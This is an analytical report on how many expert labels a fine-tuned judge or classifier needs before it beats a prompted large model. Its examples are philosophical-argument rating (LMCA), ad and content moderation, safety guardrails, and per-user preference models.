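The expert ratings come from Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), a dataset that Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) describe in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*. They built it for what they call conceptual questions, which have no answer that anyone can look up and no agreed method for settling them. These include most of philosophy and many questions about the risks of advanced AI. The experts rate objections because people who disagree about utilitarianism, for example, can often still agree that a particular objection to it is good.

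Each item in LMCA pairs a position text with a critique of it. Raters give each critique seven scores between 0 and 1. Many of the positions come from books, magazines, blogs and forums. Language models wrote about half of the 951 critiques in the first version. The dataset has since grown to 560 positions and 1,461 critiques (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*).

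| Dimension | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Centrality | how much of the position would fall if the attacked claims were false |
| Strength | how far the critique refutes the claims it attacks |
| Correctness | how much of what the critique states is true |
| Clarity | how well a careful reader can pin down what it argues |
| Dead weight | how much of it contributes nothing to the argument |
| Single issue | whether it keeps to one point |
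| Overall | its quality, all things considered |

The overall score starts from strength times centrality. If that product is 0.25, a reader who had found the position convincing should lose a quarter of their confidence in it. Raters often split the product differently between the two factors, so comparisons between raters use only the product.

One position in the dataset claims to derive an "ought" from an "is", which many philosophers think impossible. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. Both look like plain statements of fact. The argument concludes from them that Bertie ought to marry Madeline.

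One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts gave it full marks for centrality and clarity, between 0 and 0.10 for strength, and at most 0.05 overall. The objection fails because the premise only reports a moral belief, which anyone can do without making a moral claim. Another critique is that the hidden "ought" is in the second premise, because calling all of Dahlia's moral beliefs true amounts to saying that people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do. The experts rated this critique between 0.95 and 1.00.

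The two critiques open with the same sentence and reach the same conclusion, so a grader can't tell them apart by topic or tone. Claude Opus 4 gave the bad critique a score of 0.9, one of its largest errors on the dataset. In its reasoning, it wrote that the premise describes a belief, but still concluded that the premise contains a hidden "ought".

### The ranking error

The main measure is the weighted pairwise ranking error. Take two critiques of the same position, with expert overall ratings r₁ > r₂. The loss on this pair is

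- 0 if the model also rates the first one higher
- r₁ − r₂ if the model rates the second one higher
- (r₁ − r₂)/2 if the model rates them equally

The losses are averaged over the pairs for each position, then over positions. Putting a pair in the wrong order gives a loss of 0.02 if the expert ratings were 0.45 and 0.43, and about 1 for the two critiques of Aunt Dahlia's argument.

Cooper and colleagues preferred a ranking measure because models can lower their squared error by making cautious predictions. Only a few leading models had a lower squared error than always guessing the average rating, a little over 0.3. The ranking error, like a correlation, ignores calibration, so it can hide real mistakes. For example, Opus 4 gave the bad critique 0.9, which would have added no ranking error on that pair if it had given the good one 0.95.

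Random guessing had an error of 0.173 in the 2025 tests. Guessing gets half the comparisons wrong, so getting them all wrong would give an error of about 0.346. Dividing a scorer's error by 0.346 therefore gives the share of comparisons it gets wrong, weighted towards clear-cut pairs. GPT-5 had the lowest error that year, 0.080, which is a weighted share of about 23%.

### What the labels cost and how far experts agree

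Rating a short position and critique takes 5 to 15 minutes, and longer texts take more time. At 10 minutes each, 343 ratings take about 57 hours. The researcher Emery Cooper rated almost every critique, so a model fine-tuned on LMCA mainly learns her judgement.

Four experts rated the same 52 critiques, and two more rated some of them, to test how far their judgements agreed. They then met for seven to eight hours to discuss their disagreements. The meetings took perhaps 30 to 50 person-hours in total, while one person needs about nine hours to rate the 52 critiques once. Most large disagreements arose because the experts had read the texts differently, and discussion reduced nearly all of them to 0.3 or less.

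A few disagreements remained. One was over a critique of the position that poverty doesn't make people less free, because only active interference by others can. According to the critique, it is odd to call a person unfree to walk if their government removed their legs at birth, but not if they were born without legs. Four experts rated the critique 0.35, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78 overall, and their remaining disagreement was about how compelling the comparison is.

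When Emery Cooper rechecked her first ratings alone, their distance from the group's final average fell by more than a third, from 0.123 to 0.077. Cooper and colleagues measured this distance as a weighted average of the differences on all the dimensions, with half the weight on the overall score. Emery Cooper could see the best prompted judges' ratings while rechecking, but these seemed to help little compared with the rechecking itself. Someone with a few hundred noisy labels may do well to recheck some of them before collecting more.

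The LMCA team estimates the noise ceiling at a correlation of about 0.85 with the average expert rating, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI benchmarks. The best evidence on ranking error comes from the set of 52 critiques, where the experts' first ratings had errors between 0.007 and 0.024 against the final average, and GPT-5 had an error of 0.068. Those critiques concern only 19 positions, and the final average includes each expert's own revised rating, which makes the experts' errors look smaller. Still, the lowest achievable error is probably well below 0.05.

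### Reading a rating off the next token

The usual way to get a rating from a prompted judge is to have it reason in writing several times and average the ratings. This is slow, and the rating varies between runs. It is also awkward for fine-tuning, because a model that learns to reason before rating needs examples of good reasoning, and LMCA contains few comments to go with its scores. Writing an example analysis also takes an expert much longer than giving a score.

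The researchers behind *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* avoided all this by asking Qwen 3.6-27B for a single digit from 0 to 9. They did not let it write anything. They took the probabilities the model assigned to the ten digits as its next token, rescaled them to add up to 1, and computed

rating = 0·P(0) + 1·P(1) + … + 9·P(9)

If the model gives a probability of 0.5 to 6, 0.3 to 7 and 0.2 to 8, the rating is the weighted average, 6.7. The rating is then rescaled to the experts' scale from 0 to 1. Licht and colleagues found that this kind of averaging works better on political texts than taking the number a model writes. Averaging also gives the same answer every time and hardly ever produces a tie.

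For training, the researchers turned each expert rating into a target for all ten digits, shaped like a bell curve (a Gaussian):

target(d) ∝ exp(−(d − r)² / 2s²)

Here r is the expert's rating on the digit scale and s is the width of the curve. For example, if r = 3 and s = 1, the target puts 40% on the digit 3, 24% each on 2 and 4, and 5% each on 1 and 5. The loss is the cross-entropy, −Σ target(d)·log P(d), which is smallest when the model's probabilities match the target.

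Squared error on the average rating would be simpler, but it would treat a model that puts half its probability on 0 and half on 9 the same as one that splits its probability evenly between 4 and 5, because both average 4.5. The cross-entropy gives the first model a large loss if the expert's rating was in the middle. The bell curve also penalizes near misses only lightly, which is fair when the ratings are uncertain. A curve of constant width is a compromise, though, because the LMCA raters found scores between 0.2 and 0.8 hard to pin down but usually had a clear reason for a difference between 0.01 and 0.1.

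The researchers fine-tuned with LoRA, setting r = 16 in the equation given earlier. They split the data into training and test sets in five ways and made three passes over each training set.

Before training, they checked on a small sample whether skipping the written reasoning made the rankings much worse. The numbers are ranking errors, so lower is better.

| Prompted judge | Rating only | Written reasoning, three runs |
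|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6-27B | 0.1082 | 0.0997 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.0651 | 0.0501 |

Opus's probabilities aren't available, so the researchers turned off its extended thinking, asked it for a number from 0 to 99 and averaged eight answers. Reasoning lowered the error by 8% for Qwen and by 23% for Opus.

In 2025, Cooper and colleagues found that turning on thinking mode made little difference to judges' accuracy and sometimes reduced it. Claude Sonnet 4 had an error of 0.098 with thinking mode off and 0.112 with it on. But their prompt told every judge to think step by step, so models still reasoned in their answers when thinking mode was off. The newer test compares reasoning with no reasoning, so the two findings are compatible.

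### Halfway to Opus 4.8

Training lowered the error on all five test sets. The researchers also prompted Opus 4.8 and the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the same held-out critiques, with three rounds of written reasoning each. The fine-tuned Qwen model closed about half the gap between its untrained version and Opus, and often matched Sonnet.

The crossover with Qwen's own untrained version is therefore below the roughly 340 critiques in each training set. The crossover with Sonnet 4.5 seems to be near that number, and the main experiment did not reach the crossover with Opus 4.8.

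Three passes were too few. The model's ratings still barely fitted even the critiques it had trained on, scoring 0.20 on a measure where 1 is a perfect fit. The researchers repeated one of the five splits with twelve passes and set aside a quarter of the training positions to monitor progress, which left fewer critiques to learn from.

| Fourth split | Training critiques | Error, English | Error, Mandarin |
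|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0 | 0.1106 | 0.0980 |
| Three passes | 343 | 0.0758 | 0.0835 |
| Twelve passes | 262 | 0.0532 | 0.0547 |

The error on new critiques fell by another 30%, even though the model was trained on a quarter fewer labels and its fit to the training ratings rose to 0.98, which usually suggests memorising. Lambert's advice to make a single pass over the data comes from reward models trained on far more examples and would have worked badly here.

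The twelve-pass model's 0.0532 is not directly comparable with Opus's 0.0501, which comes from the small preliminary sample. By a rough estimate, the fine-tuned model could be nearly level with Opus or still clearly behind. If three passes closed exactly half the gap on this split, Opus would score about 0.041 there, and twelve passes would have closed about 80% of the gap. If Opus scored 0.050 on this split too, three passes closed 58% of the gap, which also fits "around half", and twelve passes closed 95%.

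Chance could hide either result. GPT-5's error in 2025 had a 95% interval of ±0.016 with 255 positions, and the interval would be about twice as wide with a quarter as many. Comparing two scorers on the same items reduces the uncertainty somewhat, but one split cannot show whether a difference of 0.01 is real.

### A missing learning curve

This experiment did not systematically vary the number of labels. The two trained models in the table differ in both the number of labels and the number of training passes, so any difference in their results can't be attributed to the number of labels alone.

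A curve of error against training-set size could easily mislead if the number of passes were fixed at three, because a model trained on 100 critiques would get less than a third as many updates as one trained on 343. Part of its higher error would then come from having less training rather than fewer labels. To make the comparison fair, researchers would need to train the model at each size until its error on a validation set stopped falling.

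The crossover formula from the first section gives a rough estimate of such a curve. If the error floor is 0.02, roughly what the experts achieved, and the curve passes through 0.0532 at 262 labels, then with an exponent of 0.5 the model would match an Opus error of 0.050 at about 320 labels and one of 0.041 at about 650. With an exponent of 0.3, matching 0.041 would take about 1,200 labels. These are guesses based on one measured point, but LMCA is now large enough to check them. Its 1,461 critiques would allow training sets of 150, 300, 600 and 1,000 and still leave more than 400 for validation and testing.

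### Weak critiques that sounded convincing

Most of the improvement was on bad critiques that the untrained model had rated highly. In one test set, the expert gave 100 critiques a rating of 0.1 or less.

| Author of the critique | Number | Untrained model, mean rating | Untrained, rated 0.9 or more | Trained, rated 0.9 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 58 | 0.72 | 29% | 0% |
| Human | 42 | 0.62 | 10% | 0% |

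One explanation is that the untrained model treated fluent, confident prose as a sign of a good argument. Another is the way Cooper and colleagues built LMCA. They had their best prompted judges rate many model-written critiques, then added those on which the judges disagreed most and some that the judges rated highly, whether rightly or wrongly. The dataset therefore contains more plausible-looking bad critiques than a random sample would.

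The researchers consider this selection fairly weak, and it was not aimed at Qwen 3.6-27B. It still matters for the crossover, because it makes prompted judges look worse than they would on ordinary arguments. On a random sample of critiques, the untrained model would probably start with a lower error, leaving fine-tuning less to correct.

Training must have taught the model to tell some good critiques from bad ones. Just learning to give lower ratings would also produce the zeros in the last column, but it would not change the ranking error, which depends only on the order of the ratings.

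It could have done so by recognising who wrote each critique. The 2025 paper warns that model-written critiques are disproportionately weak and that long ones by the researchers are almost always strong. A scorer could use this pattern to do well on LMCA in "meaningless ways", much as an AI detector did well on the writing benchmark. The table offers some evidence against this explanation, because the trained model also stopped giving top ratings to bad critiques by humans. A cleaner check would compute the ranking error only on pairs where a model wrote both critiques.

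### Paraphrases and Mandarin

The researchers tested whether the gain depends on wording by having both models rate rewritten versions of the critiques. The trained model kept its lead over the untrained one, and both gave the rewrites almost the same ratings as the originals. This rules out the idea that the trained model had simply memorised phrases that go with high or low ratings.

Stability under paraphrase doesn't rule out reliance on cues that survive a rewrite, such as the number of points in a critique or the type of objection. If weak critiques tend to include the objection that a position ignores the complexity of the issue, their paraphrases will include it too. Using that cue would be partly legitimate, since raters are supposed to give generic complaints little credit under the LMCA rubric. Stability also doesn't show good judgement, because the untrained model was about as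 stable but gave bad critiques an average score of around 0.7.

Translating the arguments into Mandarin changes their wording more than paraphrasing does. After three passes, the trained model did worse in Mandarin than the untrained one on two of the five splits. On the fourth split, twelve passes reduced the Mandarin error to 0.0547, almost the same as in English, so the weak transfer may have been another result of stopping too early. The fourth-split result is better evidence that the model learned something about the arguments than the paraphrase results are, although it comes from a single split.

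A harder test would pair each good critique with a copy in the same style, with one step changed so that the argument no longer works. The two critiques of Aunt Dahlia's syllogism are close to such a pair. A few hundred more pairs would show whether a rating model's scores depend on the reasoning.

### How fast the prompted judge improves

Newer judges have improved quickly on philosophical arguments, though they showed little sign of being better than older ones on creative writing. The table lists a few models from the 2025 ranking in order of version date. All had the same simple prompt without examples.

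| Prompted judge | Ranking error | Weighted share of comparisons wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, November 2023 | 0.158 | 46% |
| Claude 3 Opus, February 2024 | 0.148 | 43% |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 0.146 | 42% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | 0.103 | 30% |
| o3, April 2025 | 0.094 | 27% |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 0.080 | 23% |

The intervals are about ±0.02, so neighbouring rows are hard to separate, but the overall trend is clear. GPT-4o was only slightly better than guessing. If the test sets are about equally hard, the Qwen model trained with only three passes over 343 critiques, at 0.0758, would have narrowly beaten every judge in the 2025 ranking. But it got only halfway to Opus 4.8's result, so within a year or so the same labels were no longer enough to beat prompting a large model.

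The improvement has continued since. The Conceptual Reasoning Index, which Cooper and colleagues introduced in August 2026, combines three tests:

- LMCA counts for 60%. The score is the correlation between the model's overall ratings and the experts', times 100.
- ACCoRD counts for 20% and checks whether a model's opinions are consistent. A model that gives "A and B" a higher probability than A alone fails.
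- DTBench counts for 20%. It has 407 multiple-choice questions on decision theory, and Epoch AI puts random guessing at 40%, which the index rescales to zero.

The noise ceiling is 85 on LMCA and about 100 on both DTBench and ACCoRD, so the highest score a model can be expected to reach on the index is 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91. Claude Opus 5 led with 73.6 (±2.1) on 10 August 2026, and newer models have come out since. Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the DTBench questions correctly, so most further gains on the index have to come from LMCA and ACCoRD.

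Index scores have risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024. Cooper and colleagues loosely estimate that LMCA will start to saturate around August 2027. Once judges reach the noise ceiling, no training-set size would let fine-tuning outperform prompting, and the only reason to fine-tune for this task would be lower cost.

Fine-tuned models probably improve too, because training can start from a better open model. The best Qwen model that Cooper and colleagues ranked in 2025, with 30 billion parameters, had an error of 0.138. Qwen 3.6-27B without fine-tuning had an error of 0.0997 with written reasoning, although on a different and smaller sample.

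### The same ratings in a prompt

In the comparison with Opus 4.8, only the fine-tuned model had the benefit of the labels. Opus's prompt contained a short guide to the overall score, but not the full rubric or any rated examples. Cooper and colleagues noticed in 2025 that few-shot prompting makes judges reason much more thoroughly and prevents some, but not all, of their failures. Opus might therefore have been harder to match if its prompt had included some of the 343 rated critiques.

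The LMCA team already uses rated critiques this way to grade new ones. For example, when a position has three critiques with expert ratings, one model writes a fourth, and a second model rates it after reading the rubric and the three rated examples. Cooper and colleagues describe the resulting ratings as fairly accurate but don't report an error to compare with the fine-tuned model's.

The examples in such a prompt are unusually informative because they concern the position under discussion. They show the judge how the expert read the text and which objections she thought it had already taken into account, two of the main sources of disagreement between the human raters. Three ratings take half an hour at 10 minutes each. For someone sorting a hundred objections to a single essay, that is a quicker first step than spending 57 hours rating a training set. If the hundred objections were to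 a hundred different essays, three ratings per essay would add up to 300, about as many as the fine-tuned model needed.

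## Content moderation: hundreds of expert labels or tens of thousands

Few people could afford tens of thousands of expert ratings of philosophical arguments, but content moderators do collect labels on that scale. Two companies seem to disagree about whether that many are needed. Google's advertising team got better results from a few hundred expert labels than from about 100,000 crowdsourced ones. OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still beat its model that works from a written policy. Neither company's results show where the crossover lies, because Google reports no score for a large prompted judge and OpenAI gives no learning curve.

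### Google's few hundred labels

Krause and Chang (2025), in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, describe a form of active learning, in which the current model helps to choose the examples that people label next. They illustrate it with clickbait. Fewer than 1% of ads in ordinary traffic are clickbait, so a random sample of 400 would contain about four at most. Their loop avoids random sampling:

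1. A prompted language model reads a description of clickbait and sorts a very large pool of ads into clickbait and benign, with many mistakes.
2. A clustering program groups similar ads, separately for each label. Where a clickbait cluster overlaps a benign one, the model is probably confusing the two.
3. Within each overlap, the program picks pairs of ads that are close neighbours but have different labels. If there are too many pairs for the experts to review, it favours those that cover more of the range of ads.
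4. Experts label the chosen ads. A random part of their labels goes into fine-tuning and the rest into testing.
5. The fine-tuned model replaces the earlier one and the loop repeats, until the model agrees with the experts as well as they agree with each other or stops improving.

Krause and Chang tried this on two ad-safety tasks with two small models, Gemini Nano-1 (1.8 billion weights) and Nano-2 (3.25 billion). For the baseline, they fine-tuned the same models on about 100,000 crowdsourced labels per task, about 95% of them benign. The table shows Cohen's kappa between the models and the experts.

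| | Easier task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|
| Nano-1, 100,000 crowd labels | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| Nano-1, expert labels | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Nano-2, 100,000 crowd labels | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| Nano-2, expert labels | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| Crowd workers themselves | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Experts with each other | 0.81 | 0.78 |

The expert-labelled training sets contained about 400 ads for the easier task and 250 for the harder one. Nano-1 performed no better or worse with them, though they held only a few thousandths as much data. Nano-2 improved a good deal but still agreed with the experts slightly less than the crowd workers did. The 10,000-fold reduction in the title refers to larger production models, for which Krause and Chang give no kappas. The reduction in their reported experiments is 250-fold to 400-fold.

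The test sets have only about 250 and 150 ads. I roughly calculate that Nano-2's gain is about three standard errors on the easier task but only about one and a half on the harder one, so the second gain could be due to chance. The test ads come from the confusable pairs, so these kappas probably understate how well the models would do on ordinary ads.

The loop starts with a prompted model, but the results don't include its kappa. The experiment is therefore evidence about the quality and choice of labels, but not about where fine-tuning overtakes prompting. If a large model with a well-written policy reached a kappa of 0.6 with the experts, none of the four fine-tuned models would have matched it.

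It is also hard to tell which part of the method produced the results. The expert sets differed from the crowd sets in who labelled the ads, which ads they labelled, and what share were bad (about 40% instead of 5%). A run with 400 randomly chosen expert labels would have helped separate these effects. Krause and Chang stress label quality, and say that in their experience agreement between experts must exceed a kappa of 0.8 for the method to beat crowdsourcing reliably.

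### A model that reads the policy

Google's models learned a policy from examples of how it was applied. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), ordinary safety classifiers all work this way. Their developers collect thousands of safe and unsafe texts, and the classifier infers the policy from the differences between them.

gpt-oss-safeguard takes the policy itself as input, along with the text to classify. It writes out its reasoning about how the policy applies, then gives a verdict. OpenAI developed the approach for an internal tool called Safety Reasoner, which it trained by reinforcement learning, rewarding the model when its verdict matched that of human experts. The two public versions, with about 20 and 120 billion weights, are fine-tuned from OpenAI's open gpt-oss models.

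This makes gpt-oss-safeguard a hybrid. It was trained on expert labels, but a forum that writes a new policy about cheating in video games needs no labels to use it. The forum uses it as a prompted judge that learned some of its skill from labels made under other policies. The table shows OpenAI's results from *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), in per cent.

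| Model | All policies right | 2022 moderation set, F1 | ToxicChat, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3 | 82.9 | 79.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6 | 82.9 | 79.9 |
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2 | 82.8 | 81.3 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2 | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b, untuned | 32.5 | 80.4 | 76.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b, untuned | 32.1 | 78.7 | 75.9 |

The scores in the first column look low because the model gets credit only if its verdict is right under every policy in the prompt. A model that is right 85% of the time on each of five independent policies would score 44%. On this test, the extra training raised the untuned models' scores by 11 to 14 points, enough for the 20-billion-weight version to match gpt-5-thinking. On the two public sets it added only 2.5 to 4 points, and gpt-5-thinking still scored slightly higher on ToxicChat, which consists of real requests to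 a chatbot.

None of the rows is a classifier trained on tens of thousands of labels. OpenAI mentions such classifiers only when describing gpt-oss-safeguard's limitations. It says they "can still perform better" and recommends considering one for more complex risks, but doesn't name the risks or give scores. Since a classifier trained on 2,000 labels might also have done better, the remark shows at most that the crossover is somewhere below tens of thousands of labels for some tasks.

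### Why the numbers are a hundredfold apart

The two figures differ partly because the baselines differ. Google compared a small model trained on a few hundred expert labels with the same model trained on noisy labels, while OpenAI compared a classifier trained on tens of thousands of labels with a large reasoning model. A classifier with a kappa of 0.38 beats the first baseline but probably wouldn't beat the second, so both figures could be right even for the same task.

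Label fidelity matters more than readers might infer from the crowd workers' kappas, because bad ads are rare. Suppose 4,000 of 100,000 ads break the rules, and crowd workers catch 70% of them but wrongly flag 2% of the others. They flag 2,800 bad ads and 1,920 harmless ones, so about two-fifths of the "bad" labels are wrong. A model can average out random mistakes given enough examples, but if the workers all misread a rule in the same way, more labels only reinforce the misreading. In the crossover formula, a shared mistake raises the error floor, *e*.

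Language models can also supply accurate labels. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) reports that panels of language models follow detailed written definitions more faithfully than human annotators, who tend to fall back on intuition. Such panels could produce tens of thousands of labels cheaply. But a classifier trained on those labels mostly learns to imitate the panel, so its likely advantage over prompting is lower cost.

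Developers also need more labels when a category is rare. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) built an OpenAI classifier for eight categories, described in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, and released the 2022 test set used in the table above. In a random sample of their traffic, only 0.03% of texts contained hateful threats, so finding 100 would take about 330,000 labels. They instead gave annotators a mix of random texts, texts that the current model flagged and texts it was unsure about. This raised the share to 0.67%, so finding 100 would take about 15,000 labels. Even with this mix, tens of thousands of labels can include only a few hundred hateful threats.

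Counting only bad ads also narrows Google's gap. Its crowdsourced sets each contained about 5,000 bad ads, 30 to 50 times as many as the 100 to 160 in each expert set.

The labels also have to come from the kind of text the model will moderate. Markov and colleagues trained one model on about 90,000 public examples and 69,000 synthetic ones. For self-harm in OpenAI's own traffic, its area under the precision–recall curve was 0.086, where 1 is perfect. Adding 60,000 labelled texts from that traffic raised the score to 0.621. This is the clearest published case of OpenAI gaining from tens of thousands of labels, though it predates strong prompted judges that could serve as a comparison.

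### When 61 examples were enough

The best evidence on which examples to choose comes from Meta. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) had Qwen3 8B judge each of 677 labelled training examples six times. Its answers were inconsistent on 61 of them. They then trained the model by reinforcement learning on different subsets.

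| Training subset | Examples | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 677 | 0.87 |
| Always right before training | 566 | 0.79 |
| Answers disagreed | 61 | 0.88 |

The model learns little from an example it always gets right. One it always gets wrong may have a bad label or be too hard to learn from. Finding the 61 requires no labels, since the method only compares the model's answers with each other. A moderation team could run it on unlabelled posts and send experts only those on which the answers differ. However, the result comes from one task, and the method may work less well where the model is confidently wrong.

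The number of labels needed also depends on the training method. In a larger comparison on three of Meta's moderation tasks, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained by reinforcement learning on a few hundred examples (661 for one task, 200 for another) often matched or beat the same model after ordinary fine-tuning on tens of thousands. The prompt contained the policy, so the model only had to learn from the labels how to apply it. Liu and colleagues at Meta suggest that reinforcement learning mainly makes a model more likely to give a correct answer it could already produce.

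This comparison spans the same two orders of magnitude as the gap between Google and OpenAI, but within one company and with one starting model. It still doesn't locate a crossover, since it includes no large prompted judge. The low label count also slightly understates the supervision used, because in some runs a second, prompted model graded the reasoning. This grading raised F1 on one task from 0.49 to 0.61 for Qwen3 8B.

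Meta has good reason to want small training sets. Its policy team first labels a few hundred examples, then spends a couple of months training expert reviewers, who produce a few hundred labels a week. At 400 labels a week, 20,000 would take almost a year.

### Prompted models on real posts

By 2026, researchers were testing large prompted models against fine-tuned guardrails (safety classifiers, often built to screen conversations with AI systems). For *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) labelled 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky. The table shows results on 1,000 random posts, 2.7% of them unsafe. Every model's prompt included Bluesky's policy.

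| Scorer | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 4, 31B | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Llama 4 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| Llama Guard 4, tuned from Llama 4 | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Mistral | 0.22 | 0.88 | 0.35 |
| Shieldstral, tuned from Mistral | 0.07 | 0.96 | 0.13 |
| Bluesky's own system | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

Both guardrails did worse than the general models they started from. *Shieldstral* (2026) describes a model designed to follow any policy, with about 54 million training samples prepared for it. The model flagged a third of ordinary posts but did about as well as Mistral on posts that Bluesky had already moderated, so its main problem was with harmless material. As with the reward models that gave refusals low scores, training on labels made for another purpose can make a model less accurate at the target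 task than using no labels.

The gaps between the leading models are uncertain because the sample has only about 27 unsafe posts. The test also included no classifier fine-tuned on Bluesky's own labels, so the crossover for Bluesky is unknown.

To test labels inside a prompt, Majumdar and colleagues replaced the detailed rules with about 100 of Bluesky's past decisions. Gemini scored 0.59 with the past decisions and 0.60 with the full 3,000-word policy, and using the decisions cost 2.7 times as much. For a strong judge, writing rules seems to be a better use of an expert's time than labelling examples.

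Rules with exceptions are harder. In *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026), the model reads a conversation and a custom policy and has to list exactly the rules that the conversation breaks. With about 16 independent rules, GPT-5.5 got the whole list right in 54.0% of cases and gpt-oss-safeguard-120b in 38.6%. With exceptions and conditions added, the scores fell to 35.3% and 2.0%. When the researchers asked about one rule at a time and supplied the relevant exceptions, the two models reached 51.5% and 42.3%. The smaller model can apparently apply most rules individually but does poorly with a long policy. Language models wrote and voted on the correct answers, which may favour frontier models somewhat. Even so, gpt-oss-safeguard's narrow lead over gpt-5-thinking seems a poor guide to how it compares with newer judges.

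### When the policy changes

A crossover measured under one policy may not hold under the next. If a platform decides to allow insults aimed at politicians, some of its old labels become wrong, and a classifier trained on them will keep flagging those insults. At a hypothetical $5 per expert label, replacing 400 labels would cost $2,000 and replacing 20,000 would cost $100,000. A team that changes its policy twice a year may never collect enough labels under one version to reach a crossover in the tens of thousands.

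With a prompted judge, the team edits the prompt. In March 2026, for example, OpenAI published teen-safety policies as prompts that developers could use with gpt-oss-safeguard without retraining anything (*Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens*). A guardrail with fixed categories can't be changed this way. *SafePro* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-safeguard-20b with a custom policy detected 50.5% of unsafe requests to AI agents doing professional work, while Qwen3Guard, which has fixed categories, detected 10.9%. The custom policy still missed almost half of the unsafe requests, so a rewritten prompt needs to be tested on fresh labels.

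A platform doesn't have to replace all its old labels when its policy changes. In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) used a moderation tool built on GPT-4 to relabel the same texts under many versions of a policy. After small policy changes, people reviewed only the texts whose labels had changed. A platform could update its training set the same way, so that expert time would depend on how much the policy changed rather than on how many labels the platform had.

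They used the relabelled texts to train a 9-billion-parameter model to apply whatever policy it is given. Because the same post could violate one policy and be acceptable under another, the model could not succeed just by learning what hate speech usually looks like. On policies and texts held out from training, it scored an F1 of 91% on hate speech, against 87% for prompted GPT-4o, and 90% against 75% on toxic speech. The two models tied at 88% on self-harm and at 84% on an outside hate-speech benchmark. The outside benchmark is the fairer test because the other labels came from the same process as the training data. GPT-4o is now an old model, so a current one might well beat the trained model.

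Some policy changes affect only strictness. *FlexGuard* (2026) handles these with a fine-tuned model that gives each text a continuous risk score, so a stricter policy needs only a lower threshold. Averaged over several levels of strictness, it beat GPT-5 prompted with a rubric by nearly 10% in F1 on AI responses. But changing the threshold can't add a new rule. On SafePyramid's policies with exceptions, FlexGuard listed the broken rules correctly in only 6.2% of cases, even when asked about one rule at a time.

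In areas such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI itself uses small, fast classifiers to flag anything that might be relevant, and Safety Reasoner then applies the detailed policy to what they flag. The classifiers' labels only have to identify the topic, which should change less often than the rules about it. In some recent launches, safety reasoning has used up to 16% of total computing power.

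## Individual users' preferences: learning from tens of comparisons

A moderation policy covers everyone on a platform, so the platform can justify paying for thousands of labels. A model of one person's taste needs that person's own choices, and few people will answer more than a few dozen questions. With so few labels, fitting a small model to the choices clearly works better than prompting a small language model with them. There is less evidence on large prompted models, and it favours fine-tuning less.

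### Twenty weights per user

In *FaST*, Thonet, Kruszewski and colleagues (2025) start from a questionnaire in which every user answers the same questions by picking one of the same possible responses. They made two with GPT-4o, which also played the users. DnD has 129 situations from a fantasy role-playing game, each with three possible actions, and 10 characters who choose among them. ELIP has 100 open-ended questions, such as what civil engineering is, each with four possible answers. Its eight users cover every combination of three tastes: child-friendly or expert, concise or detailed, and humorous or impersonal. They trained on half of each questionnaire, which gave 64 choices per DnD character and 50 per ELIP user.

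Their reward model, FaRM, learns only 20 numbers per user:

1. GPT-4o reads the whole questionnaire, without anyone's choices, and lists 20 features on which the responses differ, such as humour.
2. A small language model scores every response from 1 to 5 on each feature, using the same probability-weighted average as the judge of philosophical arguments.
3. A fitting program finds one weight per feature for each user, so that the responses this user chose get high totals.

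A response's total is the sum of its feature scores, each multiplied by the user's weight for that feature. The model then predicts the user's choice with

P(response) = exp(its total) / sum of exp(total) over all the options

which is the Bradley–Terry formula when there are two options. Suppose a user has a weight of 0.8 for humour and −0.5 for detail, and four answers score 4, 3, 2 and 1 on humour and 2, 3, 4 and 5 on detail. Their totals are 2.2, 0.9, −0.4 and −1.7, and the first answer gets a probability of 73%.

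Thonet and colleagues compared FaRM with a fully fine-tuned reward model, a LoRA version, and prompts containing all of the user's training choices. The table gives the percentage of new questions on which each method picked the user's preferred response.

| Method | DnD, Llama 3B | DnD, Phi-4-mini | ELIP, Llama 3B | ELIP, Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 33.3 | 33.3 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
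| All choices in the prompt | 40.9 | 45.5 | 26.8 | 30.0 |
| The same, describing the user first | 38.0 | 43.7 | 33.0 | 37.5 |
| Reward model, fully fine-tuned | 62.6 | 63.9 | 70.9 | 72.0 |
| Reward model, LoRA | 58.8 | 60.2 | 71.0 | 71.4 |
| FaRM | 63.9 | 69.4 | 71.0 | 75.3 |

FaRM remained more accurate than the fully fine-tuned model when both were trained on 32, 16 or 8 choices, and its accuracy on ELIP held with as few as 16. Its crossover with these prompted models is therefore at 16 choices or fewer on ELIP, and below 64 on DnD.

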